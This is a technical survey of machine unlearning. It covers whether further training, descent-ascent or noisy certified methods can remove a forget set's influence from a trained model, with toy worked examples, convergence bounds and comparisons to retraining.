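# Can optimisation alone remove a dataset from a trained model? Long-run limits and short fine-tuning

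## What it means to remove data from a trained model

Machine unlearning is the task of changing a trained model so that part of its training data no longer influences it, without retraining from scratch. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, trace the term to Cao and Yang in 2015 and most of the early work to the "right to be forgotten" in European privacy law. Researchers have since applied the idea to copyrighted books, poisoned data and dangerous knowledge. Most methods briefly continue the kind of training that produced the model, but with a different objective. Researchers have paid less attention to whether such training could remove the data if there were no limit on its length.

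In an explainer on unlearning, Georgiev, Park and colleagues describe a developer who has trained a language model on a large body of text and must now produce a model that never "read" Harry Potter. The developer could retrain on everything else, but that takes more compute the larger the model is. Ruining the model's performance on the books takes little compute, but much of their text is ordinary English, so the model would get worse at that too. The developer wants a shortcut from the existing model to the one that retraining would have produced.

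The Harry Potter text is the forget set, the examples whose influence has to go. Everything else is the retain set. The original model comes from training on both sets together, and the retrained model from training on the retain set alone, from scratch. (Other names for the retrained model in the literature are "oracle", "golden model" and "gold standard".)

### Training, minima and interpolation

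A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. The loss measures how badly the model does on an example, and gradient descent lowers the average loss in small steps. Each step computes the gradient, the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction. The learning rate sets the size of the step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a small random batch of examples at each step, which makes the path noisy. A minimum is a point from which no small move lowers the loss. The gradient is zero there, so how the loss changes nearby depends on the curvature, with the loss rising steeply in some directions and staying nearly flat in others. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, gives the curvature in every direction.

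At an ordinary minimum, the gradients of individual examples may be large but cancel out. Large models usually reach a stronger condition, interpolation, in which one setting of the parameters minimises the loss of every example at once. The *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* (2023) states that this generically holds for a linear model once parameters outnumber examples, and *The Power of Interpolation* (2017) treats it as the usual situation in modern over-parametrised learning. This is a problem for unlearning because, when every example has a gradient of zero, neither further descent on the retain set nor ascent on the forget set changes the parameters.

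A model with two parameters illustrates what removing data involves. The model predicts $a x_1 + b x_2$, and its loss is half the squared error. The retain set is one example with inputs (1, 0) and target 1, and the forget set is one example with inputs (0, 1) and target 1. Gradient descent from $a = b = 0$ on both examples ends at $a = 1$, $b = 1$, with both fitted exactly. Retraining from the same start on the retain example alone ends at $a = 1$, $b = 0$, because $b$ does not affect the prediction on that example. The forget set therefore changes only $b$, and removing its influence means bringing $b$ from 1 to 0. The retain example's loss is curved along $a$ but flat along $b$, so gradient descent on that loss does not change $b$.

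Many unlearning methods therefore use descent-ascent: each step lowers the loss on the retain set and raises it on the forget set. Chang and Khanna (2026), in *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*, write the update, with $w_k$ for the parameters after $k$ steps and $\eta$ for the learning rate, as

$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \eta\,[(1-\alpha)\, g_{\text{retain}} - \alpha\, g_{\text{forget}}],$$

where each $g$ is the average gradient over a batch from the set in question and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, weights forgetting against retaining. In the two-parameter model, $b$ sits exactly still under this rule if it starts at exactly 1. Give it a small nudge and its distance from 1 grows by a factor of $1 + \eta\alpha$ at every step.

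### Three standards of success

Authors use at least three standards to judge whether data has been removed from a trained model, and much of the disagreement in the later argument comes from switching between them.

The least demanding standard is escape, in which the optimiser leaves the original solution and does not come back. Chang and Khanna use this standard in their analysis. They place the original minimum at zero and count unlearning as successful if the expected squared size of $w_k$ grows without limit as $k$ increases, and as failed if it stays bounded. In an appendix, they defend this choice by arguing that no single definition of unlearning covers every use, and that forget-set loss and distance in parameter space are among the most common measures in the field. Both points are fair, but escape specifies only what the model moves away from. In the two-parameter model with $\eta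 = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.3$, for example, descent-ascent escapes whether $b$ is nudged down to 0.99 or up to 1.01. In the first case, $b$ passes the retrained value of 0 at about step 156 and reaches about −70 by step 300. In the second, it climbs forever and never passes 0.

A stricter standard is arrival at the retrained model. Since training involves chance (the random starting point, the order of the batches), retraining twice gives two slightly different models, and the target is properly a distribution of models. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, call unlearning exact when the unlearned model has the same distribution as the retrained one, and approximate when some chosen distance between the two distributions stays below a tolerance. A common version borrows from differential privacy, the theory of limiting what a computation reveals about any one person's data. It requires, for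 every set $R$ of possible parameter settings,

$$\Pr[\text{unlearned} \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{retrained} \in R] + \delta,$$

and the same with the two models exchanged. Small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean that someone who examined the parameters could hardly tell which procedure had produced them. Certified unlearning is a proof that a method meets this condition for stated values.

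Experimenters can't directly compare the distributions of parameters for large networks, so they compare outputs. In *Ascent Fails to Forget*, for example, Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) compared the predictions of 100 unlearned models with those of 100 retrained ones.

Under the retraining standard, unlearning should remove only the difference that training on the forget set made. A model retrained without that set will often still get a forgotten example right because it has learned from similar ones, and then the unlearned model should get it right too. Georgiev and colleagues give the example of a line in Harry Potter about a man making telephone calls and shouting, which could just as well come from another novel or a legal case. Triantafillou and colleagues describe the opposite extreme, a picture of a cat labelled "chair". A model can fit that label if the picture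 is in its training data but would hardly produce it otherwise, so removal should change the model's answer. Triantafillou and colleagues would rename this task "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for the removal of a whole concept or behaviour of which the forget set is a sample. This report follows the older and still more common usage, in which "unlearning" means removing the effect of training on the forget set.

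The remaining standard is that the material should not return when the model trains further. Such a return is called relearning, and it is least surprising when the further training uses the forgotten examples themselves. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) hold that in principle a perfectly unlearned model should not recover the forgotten content from harmless data that does not contain it.

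Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, tested this on models they could compare with one retrained without the forget set. They trained small image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 training pictures in ten classes, and used atypical pictures of aeroplanes as the forget set. After unlearning, accuracy on those pictures was around 50%, about the same as the retrained model's. They then trained the unlearned models further on the retain set alone. Across a wide variety of unlearning methods, accuracy on the forgotten aeroplanes rose back to nearly 100%, even though the retain set contained none of those pictures. The retrained model, given the same further training, stayed at 50%. When the forget set contained typical pictures instead, the unlearned models behaved much like the retrained one.

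Siddiqui and colleagues' test compares the unlearned model with a retrained one, because some recovery may be plain generalisation. They ask only that the unlearned model recover no more than the retrained model does under the same further training.

If the unlearned and retrained models have nearly the same distribution of parameters, further training affects them in nearly the same way, so a model that meets the retraining standard also resists relearning. Matching outputs doesn't guarantee this resistance: the aeroplane classifiers matched on forget-set accuracy but diverged with further training. A model can also resist relearning without matching the retrained model. A two-parameter model with $b$ at −70 will never recover the forget example from further training on the retain example, yet it is far from the retrained model.

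### A fixed number of steps, or the limit

All of this also depends on when the model is evaluated. Short fine-tuning means taking a small, fixed number of further steps from the original model and then evaluating the result. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues note that descent-ascent methods typically run this way, for a few passes over the data, with no clear rule for stopping. Asymptotic unlearning concerns where the optimiser goes as the number of steps grows without bound. With noisy training, it may approach a stationary distribution (a spread of parameter settings that stays the same under further training) rather than a single point.

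Results from short fine-tuning runs are hard to interpret on their own. In *Understanding Fine-tuning in Approximate Unlearning*, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2024) report an experiment on CIFAR-10 in which the forget set was an entire class. They score a method by how often the model fails on that class. The retrained model scored 100%, while a model fine-tuned on the other classes scored about 8% in roughly a thirtieth of the running time. This could equally mean that fine-tuning does not remove data or that the run was too short.

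The two-parameter model shows how different the cases that produce such a figure can be. The table adds weight decay, a standard part of training that pulls every parameter slightly toward zero at each step. The learning rate is 0.1 throughout, the decay strength is 0.01, and the retrained value of $b$ is 0.

| Further training | $b$ at the start | $b$ after 100 steps | $b$ in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
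| Descent on the retain set | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Descent on the retain set, with weight decay | 1 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Descent-ascent, $\alpha = 0.3$ | 0.99 | 0.81 | falls without bound |

At step 100, all three models still retain most of what they learned from the forget set, and descent-ascent looks best. In the limit, only weight decay ends at the retrained value.

The long-run limit matters even though no one will run a method that far, because if the limit is wrong, more computing does not help. Plain descent on the retain set would leave $b$ at 1 after a billion steps. Ding and colleagues prove a more general version for linear models with more parameters than examples. They model fine-tuning as a move to the nearest solution that fits the retain set, which is the original model itself, since it already fits that set. A method with a wrong limit can still pass through the right solution on the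 way, as descent-ascent does near step 156, but it has to be stopped at the right moment. Georgiev and colleagues call this difficulty the "missing targets" problem. Without a retrained model, nobody knows what loss each forgotten example should end up with, and different examples reach their proper values at different times, so no single stopping time suits them all.

If the limit is right, unlearning will succeed given enough steps, but it may need impractically many, and more than retraining from scratch would. With weight decay, $b$ needs about 4,600 steps to come within 0.01 of zero, whereas retraining the same model from scratch gets $a$ within 1% of its final value in 44 steps.

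Chang and Khanna's theory, published in February 2026, addresses "whether a set is unlearnable in asymptotic manner through optimization", as opposed to what happens in a fine-tuning regime. They credit Golatkar and colleagues with comparing weights at infinite time, for a quadratic loss, in 2020, but they make the limit itself the object of study. They use "unlearnable" to mean "able to be unlearned". This is nearly the opposite of its meaning in the machine learning term "unlearnable examples", which refers to data deliberately altered so that a model training on them learns nothing useful.

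The literature contains three views on whether further training can remove a dataset's influence. The first is that enough further training on the retain set, with suitable noise or regularisation (a penalty such as weight decay), produces the model that retraining would have produced. The second is that further training leaves the forget set's influence in place, or moves the model somewhere that retraining would never have led. Chang and Khanna develop the third view, that the outcome depends on the geometry of the data, specifically on how closely the curvature of the forget examples aligns with that of the retained ones.

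## The case that enough further training removes the data

Suppose a developer trains the original model further on the retain set alone, with the same update rule that retraining would use. This run differs from retraining only in that it starts from the original model rather than from fresh random parameters, so the forget set can affect the outcome only through that starting point. If the training process reaches the same limit from every starting point, both runs must end at the same model (or, with noisy training, at the same distribution of models), and the forget set's influence is gone.

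The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject its premise. The conclusion is that further training meets the full retraining standard, which requires more than leaving the old solution. Researchers have proved that training has a single limit if the loss curves upward in every direction, and also if random noise is added at every step. Both proofs give a rate of convergence, which determines whether getting near the limit is practical.

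### Curvature in every direction

A loss is strongly convex if its curvature is at least some positive number $\mu$ in every direction, at every setting of the parameters. Such a loss is shaped like a bowl and has exactly one minimum. It is also smooth if its curvature never exceeds some larger number $\beta$.

Consider two gradient-descent runs on the retain-set loss $F$, one currently at $w$ and the other at $v$. After one more step, the gap between them is

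$$w' - v' = (w - v) - \eta\,[\nabla F(w) - \nabla F(v)].$$

The difference between the two gradients equals $\bar H (w - v)$, where $\bar H$ is the average Hessian along the line from $v$ to $w$. The new gap is therefore $(I - \eta \bar H)(w - v)$, with $I$ the identity matrix. In a direction where $\bar H$ has curvature $c$, the step multiplies the gap by $1 - \eta c$. If $\eta$ is at most $1/\beta$, this factor is never negative and never above $1 - \eta\mu$, so after $k$ steps

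$$\|w_k - v_k\| \le (1 - \eta\mu)^k\, \|w_0 - v_0\|.$$

This is geometric contraction. A run that starts at the minimum stays there, so setting $v_0$ to the minimum gives the speed at which any other run approaches the retrained model.

A model with a single parameter $w$ illustrates this. The training data are the numbers 0, 0, 0 and 10, and the loss is the average of half the squared difference between $w$ and each data point. This loss is smallest at the mean of the data, so the original model has $w = 2.5$ and the model retrained without the 10 has $w = 0$. The loss on the retain set, the three zeros, has curvature 1 everywhere, so each gradient step with a learning rate of 0.5 halves the distance to the retrained model. Starting from 2.5, $w$ falls to 0.625 after two steps and 0.0024 after ten.

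This works because the original model does not fit the retained numbers. At that model, each retained number has a gradient of 2.5, and these gradients move the model to 0. A model that already fits its retain set has no such gradients to move it. The same formula shows why weight decay worked so slowly in the earlier two-parameter model. A decay strength of 0.01 gives a curvature of only 0.01 along $b$, so at a learning rate of 0.1 the factor is 0.999.

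Strong convexity also limits how far the original model can be from the retrained one. At the original minimum, the gradients of all the examples sum to zero, so the retained gradients sum to minus the forgotten ones. Suppose the forget set has $m$ examples, the retain set has $n$, and no example's gradient is ever longer than $G$. The average retained gradient at the original model is then at most $mG/n$ in length. Since the gradient of a strongly convex loss grows at least $\mu$ times as fast as the distance from the minimum, the distance between the two models is at most

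$$\frac{mG}{n\mu}.$$

*Less Noise, Same Certificate* (Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal, 2026) uses this bound to analyse unlearning. In the four-number example, the forgotten point has a gradient of length 7.5 at the original model. Dividing by the three retained points gives 2.5, which is exactly the distance between the models. With a million retained examples and one to forget, the original model starts very close to the target.

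### Descent-to-Delete and the noise at the end

Contraction shrinks the deleted example's influence but never to exactly zero. After ten steps the model in the example is at 0.0024, and someone who knows the procedure can multiply by 1,024 to recover the original 2.5. If they also know that the three retained numbers are 0, they can infer that the deleted number was 10. Because the computation is exact, even a tiny remainder can contain everything about the deleted example.

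Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020), in *Descent-to-Delete*, use random noise to mask the remaining difference from a retrained model. Their method starts at the minimum of the original loss and takes a fixed number of projected gradient steps on the retain set. If a step leaves an allowed region of parameter space, the projection moves the parameters back to the nearest point inside it. The method then adds Gaussian noise to every parameter and publishes the result. The retrained model used for comparison gets noise of the same size.

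The two published models now have overlapping distributions, and the amount of noise determines how well anyone can tell them apart. If the models are at most $\Delta$ apart before the noise, a standard result from differential privacy certifies unlearning with parameters $\varepsilon$ (up to 1) and $\delta$ when the noise has standard deviation

$$\sigma \ge \frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}.$$

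For $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the noise needs a standard deviation of about 4.8 times $\Delta$. The value of $\Delta$ has to cover every possible deletion request, since noise fitted to one request could reveal that request. If all data must lie between 0 and 10, removing one number out of four shifts the mean by at most 2.5, so the example is already the worst case. Publishing the original model before any further steps would need noise with a standard deviation of 12, enough to obscure the model. After ten steps, 0.012 is enough. Each step halves the noise that the certificate requires, and in the limit it requires none, because the model reaches the optimum for the remaining data.

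A service that handles personal data will get many deletion requests, one after another. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) describes how Descent-to-Delete starts each request from the parameters left by the previous one, with a running time that stays constant or grows only logarithmically with the number of requests. Contraction keeps the errors from accumulating. Suppose each deletion moves the minimum by at most $\Delta$, and the developer then trains the model for enough steps to halve its distance from the new minimum. The remaining error is at most $\Delta/2$ after the first request and $3\Delta/4$ after the second, and it never exceeds $\Delta$ after any number of requests.

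This bookkeeping assumes that the developer keeps the parameters from before the noise was added. Neel and colleagues distinguish certificates that cover only the published output from stricter "perfect" ones that cover the algorithm's whole internal state. The difference matters for the claim that data has been removed, because a developer with only an output certificate may still have a file from which someone could reconstruct the deleted example.

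### Noise at every step

A non-convex loss can have several minima, and the starting point determines which one plain gradient descent reaches. The original model may therefore be near a minimum that retraining on the retain set would rarely reach. Adding noise at every step, rather than only once at the end, gives the run a chance to escape any minimum.

Chien, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Langevin Unlearning*, use the same noisy rule for training and for unlearning:

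$$w_{k+1} = \Pi\!\left(w_k - \eta\,\nabla F(w_k) + \sqrt{2\eta\sigma^2}\; W_k\right).$$

Here $W_k$ is a fresh draw of standard Gaussian noise in every coordinate, $\sigma^2$ sets its strength, and $\Pi$ is the projection onto a ball of radius $r$. When a deletion request arrives, the algorithm replaces the unwanted example with another, chosen arbitrarily, to keep the dataset the same size. It then continues training on the new dataset's loss.

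They prove that this process has exactly one stationary distribution and converges to it from every starting point. The theorem assumes that the gradient is continuous and that the region of allowed parameters is closed, convex and bounded, with positive volume. Only the region, which the developer chooses, has to be convex, so the loss can have any number of local minima.

The reason lies in the noise. Since the region and the gradients on it are bounded, one gradient step can carry the parameters only a limited distance. From anywhere within that distance, Gaussian noise can take them to any part of the region, with a probability that may be minute but has a fixed lower bound. Now run two copies of the process from different starts. The lower bound makes it possible to correlate their noise so that, at every step, they have at least some fixed chance $p$ of landing on the same point. Once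 they meet, the same noise can drive both, and they stay together. The chance that they are still apart after $k$ steps is at most $(1-p)^k$, which goes to zero. A rugged loss can make $p$ extremely small, but it can't make it zero. (The published proof relies on general theorems about Markov chains, processes whose next state depends only on the present one, but it uses the same lower bound.)

This is the most general form of the opening argument. A model trained by this rule for long enough is a draw from the stationary distribution for the full dataset. Whatever the forget set contains, further training on the retain set moves the model to the stationary distribution for the retain set, which is also where noisy retraining ends.

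The price is in the rate. Chien and colleagues measure the distance between the unlearned and retrained distributions by Rényi divergence, which for distributions $P$ and $Q$ and an order $q$ above 1 is

$$D_q(P\,\|\,Q) = \frac{1}{q-1}\,\log\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\!\left[\left(\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right)^{q}\right].$$

They take the larger of its values in the two directions, and a bound on it converts into a certificate with $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. If the divergence is $\varepsilon_0$ when unlearning begins, then after $K$ steps it is at most

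$$\varepsilon_0 \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{q}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} R_k\right),$$

provided that the loss is smooth and has bounded gradients. Each $R_k$ is positive, and its size depends on convexity.

For a strongly convex loss, $R_k$ can be as large as $\eta\mu$. For other losses it depends on a constant that describes how hard it is for the noisy process to spread through the region. Under a convex loss with flat directions this constant can grow by a fixed amount at each step, and under a non-convex loss by a fixed factor, in both cases up to a ceiling that contains the term

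$$\exp\!\left(\frac{4(r+\eta G)^2}{2\eta\sigma^2}\right).$$

Putting in modest numbers shows how much this costs. Take a radius of 1, a learning rate of 0.1, a noise strength $\sigma^2$ of 1, bounds of 1 on gradients and curvature, and an order of 2. With strong convexity and $\mu = 1$, the guarantee cuts the divergence by a factor of about 2.7 every 20 steps. For a non-convex loss at the ceiling, the same cut takes about 12 trillion steps. Reducing $\sigma^2$ to a quarter raises the exponent from 24 to 97. (These constants come from a corrected version of the paper, which fixed two calculation errors in the results for losses without strong convexity.)

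Chien and colleagues expect this upper bound to be loose, but some of the slowness is real. With small steps, the stationary distribution is close to one proportional to $e^{-F/\sigma^2}$. Weak noise therefore concentrates the model on low losses, as a developer wants, but makes crossings between valleys rare. Strong noise makes crossings common but leaves the model moving among poor solutions. The theorem guarantees that unlearning ends where noisy retraining ends, but at high noise both models may perform poorly.

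A slow rate also undermines the theorem's assumption that training has finished, meaning that the original model is already a draw from its stationary distribution. If reaching that distribution takes trillions of steps, no real training run has reached it, and the original and retrained models both still depend on where they started. Chien and colleagues can allow for unfinished training by adding the remaining distance to the bound, but this helps only if that distance is small.

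The experiments used logistic regression (a linear classifier) with a penalty that makes the loss strongly convex, a setting where the bound is usable. One noisy step was enough to certify the removal of a single example, with accuracy similar to retraining, both in telling handwritten 3s from 8s and in a task that used features from a ready-made image network. Removing 100 examples at $\varepsilon = 1$ took up to about 2,500 steps, compared with the 10,000 allowed for retraining. The retraining runs started from a distribution centred on 1,000, chosen to place them well away from the solution, so the fourfold difference partly reflects that distant start.

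### What removal costs compared with retraining

Retraining is exact by definition, so further training is worthwhile only if it uses fewer resources. *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses* (2026) identifies the need to store the full dataset as the main drawback of retraining. Further training on the retain set also needs the retained data, so any saving must be in computing time.

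Under contraction, starting from the original model instead of a fresh start saves a fixed number of steps. In the four-number example, reaching an error of 0.01 takes 8 steps from the original model at 2.5 and 14 from a fresh start at 100. A stricter tolerance adds the same number of steps to both runs, give or take one for rounding, so the saving becomes a smaller share of the total. The table's third start, at 1,000, is where the original model would be if the number to forget were 4,000 instead of 10.

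| Starting point | Steps to reach 0.01 | Steps to reach 0.0001 | Steps to reach 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, forgetting 10 (2.5) | 8 | 15 | 22 |
| Fresh start (100) | 14 | 20 | 27 |
| Original model, forgetting 4,000 (1,000) | 17 | 24 | 30 |

The bounds for noisy training have the same form. For strongly convex losses with bounded gradients, Chien and colleagues show that training on $n$ examples with noise already leaves the distributions with and without one example within a divergence of order $1/n^2$. Starting from there rather than from a random point saves at least

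$$\frac{q}{\eta\mu}\log\frac{\mu^2 n^2}{16\,G^2}$$

steps for almost any random start in a large region. With the earlier settings and 10,000 examples, that is about 313 steps, whatever $\varepsilon$ the developer wants. The saving grows with the logarithm of the dataset. The non-convex case has a similar estimate, but it rests on the simplifying assumption that the rate doesn't depend on the size of the dataset.

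Real training uses small batches, and Chien, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Machine Unlearning via Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extend the certificate to them. Consider two training runs on datasets that differ in one example, with the same batches in the same order and the same noise. Once per pass over the data, the differing example pushes the runs apart by at most $2\eta G/b$, where $b$ is the batch size. Every step also shrinks the gap by the factor $c = 1 - \eta\mu$, and a pass has $n/b$ steps. After long training, the gap can therefore be no more than

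$$Z = \frac{2\eta G}{b\,(1 - c^{\,n/b})}.$$

Unlearning for $K$ passes then reduces the divergence to at most $\frac{q Z^2}{2\eta\sigma^2}\, c^{\,2Kn/b}$. This holds if each example's loss is smooth, strongly convex and has bounded gradients, if $\eta$ is at most $1/\beta$, and if the original training ran long enough. For retraining, the starting gap is on the order of the region's radius instead of $Z$. With 10,000 examples, batches of 100, a learning rate of 0.01 and $\mu$, $G$ and $r$ all equal to 1, $Z$ is about 0.0003 and the region is 2 across, so the warm start saves about nine passes over the data. If the loss is convex but not strongly convex, $c$ is 1, so there is no contraction, and the divergence for noisy iterations of this kind falls only in inverse proportion to the number of steps.

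Smaller batches shrink the gap more per pass, but the gap starts larger, and very small batches can make the model worse. In logistic regression tests, Chien and colleagues' method matched the usefulness of earlier certified methods with 2% of the gradient computations those methods needed when it used small batches, and 10% when it used the full dataset at each step. These percentages are relative to other unlearning methods, not to retraining.

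#### Forget data unlike the rest

All these savings assume that the original model is near the retrained one. Allouah, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *The Utility and Complexity of In- and Out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning*, ask what happens when it isn't. Their basic method approximates the minimum on the retain set, starting from the original model, and adds Gaussian noise at the end. The certificate needs a smooth loss and a unique minimum, but no convexity, so it also covers some non-convex problems such as principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. If the loss is strongly convex and the method uses full gradient descent, the cost is of order

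$$nd\,\log\!\left(1 + \frac{d}{\tau\varepsilon}\,D^2\right),$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters, $\tau$ is the acceptable excess loss on the retain set and $D$ is the largest distance between the original and retrained minima over the permitted forget sets. The factor $nd$ is the cost of one full gradient. Training from scratch costs the same, except that $D$ becomes the distance from the fresh start.

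If the forget examples resemble the rest of the data and the gradients are bounded, $D$ is proportional to the fraction of the data removed. Allouah and colleagues show that a developer can then delete a constant fraction of the dataset at a fixed level of error, however many parameters the model has. The developer could also satisfy the certificate by training with differential privacy and ignoring deletion requests, but this allows fewer deletions the more parameters the model has.

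For unusual forget examples there may be no limit on $D$. Allouah and colleagues prove that there is a loss with curvature exactly 1 for which, given any retain set and any distance, a single forget example can put the original minimum that far from the retrained one. Half the squared error is such a loss. In the last row of the table, forgetting the number 4,000 takes 17 steps from the original model and 14 from a fresh start, and more extreme numbers would widen the difference without limit. Known lower bounds on gradient methods then imply that unlearning can be slower than retraining, even for one example.

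This result limits how much computation further training can save compared with retraining, but it doesn't change the long-run limit, because further training still ends at 0. A developer who recognised the situation could discard the original model and retrain, but recognising it may be hard. Allouah and colleagues point to earlier work in which attackers planted data designed to make later deletions slow.

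The proposed remedy changes how the original model is trained. At each training step, it sorts the examples' gradients separately for every parameter, discards the largest and smallest few, and averages the rest. On the numbers 0, 0, 0 and 4,000, discarding one from each end leaves only zeros, so the original model is already at the retrained value. In general, the computation needed for unlearning then depends on the fraction of data removed and how badly the retrained model fits its own data, but no longer on how unusual the forget data are. The proof requires every example's loss to be smooth and strongly convex, and the forget set to be at most a third of the data, or less if the curvatures differ widely between directions. In a linear regression test with 1,000 examples, unlearning could be ten times slower after ordinary training than after this robust version. The drawback is that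 the procedure also ignores unusual examples that nobody asks to remove, so the original model would be worse for someone who wanted the 4,000 to count.

#### Less noise and cheaper steps

Two papers from 2026 make certified unlearning less demanding in different ways. Heinzler and colleagues observe that most certified methods take their noise levels from differential privacy, which has to hide the difference between any two neighbouring datasets. Unlearning compares two models that share a retain set, so the noise only has to hide the largest change that deleted data could make given that retain set, which they call retain sensitivity. For example, if the retained numbers are 5, 5 and 5 and all data lie between 0 and 10, a fourth number can shift the mean by at most 1.25. Across all datasets of four numbers in that range, the largest possible shift is 2.5, so half the noise is enough for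 this retain set.

For models that minimise an average loss, the gain comes from curvature. A worst-case analysis must assume the smallest curvature any dataset could produce, which is often just the penalty strength $\lambda$. If the retain set has a larger minimum curvature, $\lambda_R$, the bound on how far a deletion moves the model is multiplied by $\lambda/\lambda_R$. Descent-to-Delete also needs fewer steps, because larger curvature gives faster contraction. In tests on handwritten digits with a weak penalty, classifiers with worst-case noise performed close to chance, whereas those with noise calibrated to the retain set performed close to retrained models at the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$.

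The developer needs full access to the retain set for this, and Heinzler and colleagues leave open how to compute the sensitivity efficiently. The loss on the retained data must also curve in every direction. A linear model with more parameters than examples always has directions without curvature, and the advantage over the penalty then disappears. For the digit experiments, Heinzler and colleagues first projected the images to between 15 and 50 dimensions.

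In *Variance-Reduced (ε, δ)-Unlearning using Forget Set Gradients*, Van Waerebeke, Lorenzi and colleagues (2026) study the computation needed by methods that sample individual examples instead of computing full gradients. Sampling reduces the computation per step but makes each step noisier. Retraining this way takes a number of steps proportional to $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ is the target excess loss as a fraction of its starting value. According to the paper, the best earlier certified method, which adds noise and then fine-tunes, needs a number proportional to $\rho^2/\tau^2$, where $\rho$ is the fraction of the data to forget. Ignoring constants, this method therefore takes fewer steps than retraining only when $\tau$ is above $\rho^2$. For a forget set of 1%, retraining takes fewer steps if the target excess loss is below about a ten-thousandth of its starting value.

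Their own method brings the cost down to order $\rho^2/\tau$, which keeps the advantage at any accuracy. It replaces the gradient of a sampled retain example with

$$\nabla \ell(w, \text{retain}) - \nabla \ell(w^*, \text{retain}) - \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\,\nabla \ell(w^*, \text{forget}),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one example and $w^*$ is the original model. The last two terms average to zero, because the retained and forgotten gradients balance at the original minimum. In the four-number example they are $-2.5$ and $+2.5$. They therefore leave the average step unchanged but cancel much of the sampling noise. With half the squared error, the first two terms combine to $w - w^*$ whichever retain example comes up, and the noise from sampling the retain set vanishes altogether.

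The forget term raises the loss on the forget set, as in descent-ascent, but its gradient comes from the fixed original model. The average step is zero at the retrained model, so the algorithm settles there, whereas ordinary descent-ascent generally keeps moving. Van Waerebeke and colleagues also prove that when $\rho$ is small, their method is faster than any certified gradient method that ignores the forget set, at low error and on the hardest losses in the class they study. In a logistic regression test with a budget of ten passes, their method had the lowest excess loss for forget fractions from 0.1% to 10%, by nearly two orders of magnitude at the smallest fractions.

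The conditions are strict. Each example's loss must be smooth and strongly convex, with bounded gradients, and the analysis assumes that the original model exactly minimises its training loss. The full bound also depends on the number of parameters $d$, and relative to retraining it is roughly proportional to $d\rho^2$. It guarantees a saving only when $\rho$ is below about $1/\sqrt{d}$. For a million parameters, this limit is about one example in a thousand, and the remaining factors lower it further.

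### Which conditions deep networks fail

Some of the assumptions are easy to satisfy. Clipping, which shortens any gradient above a set length, bounds the gradients, and projection keeps the parameters in a bounded region. Networks can use smooth activation functions (the nonlinear step in each unit) instead of the common one with a kink, which makes their gradients continuous. Chien and colleagues' theorem on the stationary distribution therefore applies to real architectures in principle.

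Strong convexity fails for deep models, and it can fail for linear ones too. Pandey, Auddy and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions*, examine linear regression with a squared penalty of strength $\lambda$. The squared error on one example is curved only along that example's input vector. In directions perpendicular to it, the only curvature comes from the example's share of the penalty, $2\lambda/n$. When a model has about as many parameters as examples, then as the dataset grows, the largest curvature of each example's loss can stay bounded only if the smallest shrinks towards zero. Certificates that assume fixed bounds on both for every example then guarantee nothing.

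Unlearning can still work when those conditions fail. Pandey and colleagues prove that one Newton step (a jump to the minimum of the local quadratic approximation) followed by Gaussian noise works in this regime, under a version of certification suited to many dimensions. The number of examples it can remove must grow more slowly than the fourth root of the dataset's size, which is about 30 for a million examples. Their models are still regularised regressions, with no hidden layers.

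In a deep network, the curvature is negative in some directions at many settings of the parameters. Weight decay adds the same positive amount everywhere, but at ordinary strengths this may not be enough to offset the negative curvature. When it isn't, no $\mu$ exists, and two runs can drift apart instead of moving closer together. The weaker condition in Allouah and colleagues' certificate, a unique minimum, also fails, since large networks usually have many settings that fit the data equally well. The original and retrained runs then lack the common point to approach that the proof requires.

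Of this family of guarantees, only the one based on added noise holds without convexity. It doesn't apply to ordinary training, which adds no Gaussian noise. The randomness of SGD can't replace that noise, because it comes from differences between the examples' gradients and so nearly vanishes once a network interpolates its training data.

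## The case that further training leaves the data in place

If a model fits every retained example exactly, the loss gradient on each one is zero, so further training on the retain set does not change the parameters. Whatever the forget set contributed to them stays there however long training runs.

Many settings of a large model's parameters fit the retain set, and the starting point determines which one training reaches. In the two-parameter model, every point $(1, b)$ fits the retained example, so retraining from (0, 0.3) ends at (1, 0.3), while further training from the original weights stays at (1, 1).

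The same thing happens in any linear model with squared error. The gradient on one example is a multiple of that example's input vector, so training on the retain set moves the parameters only along combinations of retained inputs and never changes the component perpendicular to all of them. In *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization*, Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025) prove that when a linear model has more parameters than examples and training starts from zero, the retrained model is exactly the original model without this perpendicular component, so further training preserves the part that unlearning has to remove.

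Data can also stay in place when the model doesn't fit exactly. *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (2022) describes such a case for k-means, which groups points by alternately assigning each to its nearest centre and moving each centre to the mean of its points. One outlier determines the grouping, and later data don't change it. Something similar happens with two centres and the points (0, 0), (2.4, 0), (0, 2), (2.4, 2) and (1.2, 4). The best grouping puts the three upper points together and the two lower ones together. If (1.2, 4) is then deleted, the best grouping becomes left against right, with a total squared distance of 4. But k-means started from the old centres stays at upper against lower, with a total of 5.76.

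### Fine-tuning and masking in linear models

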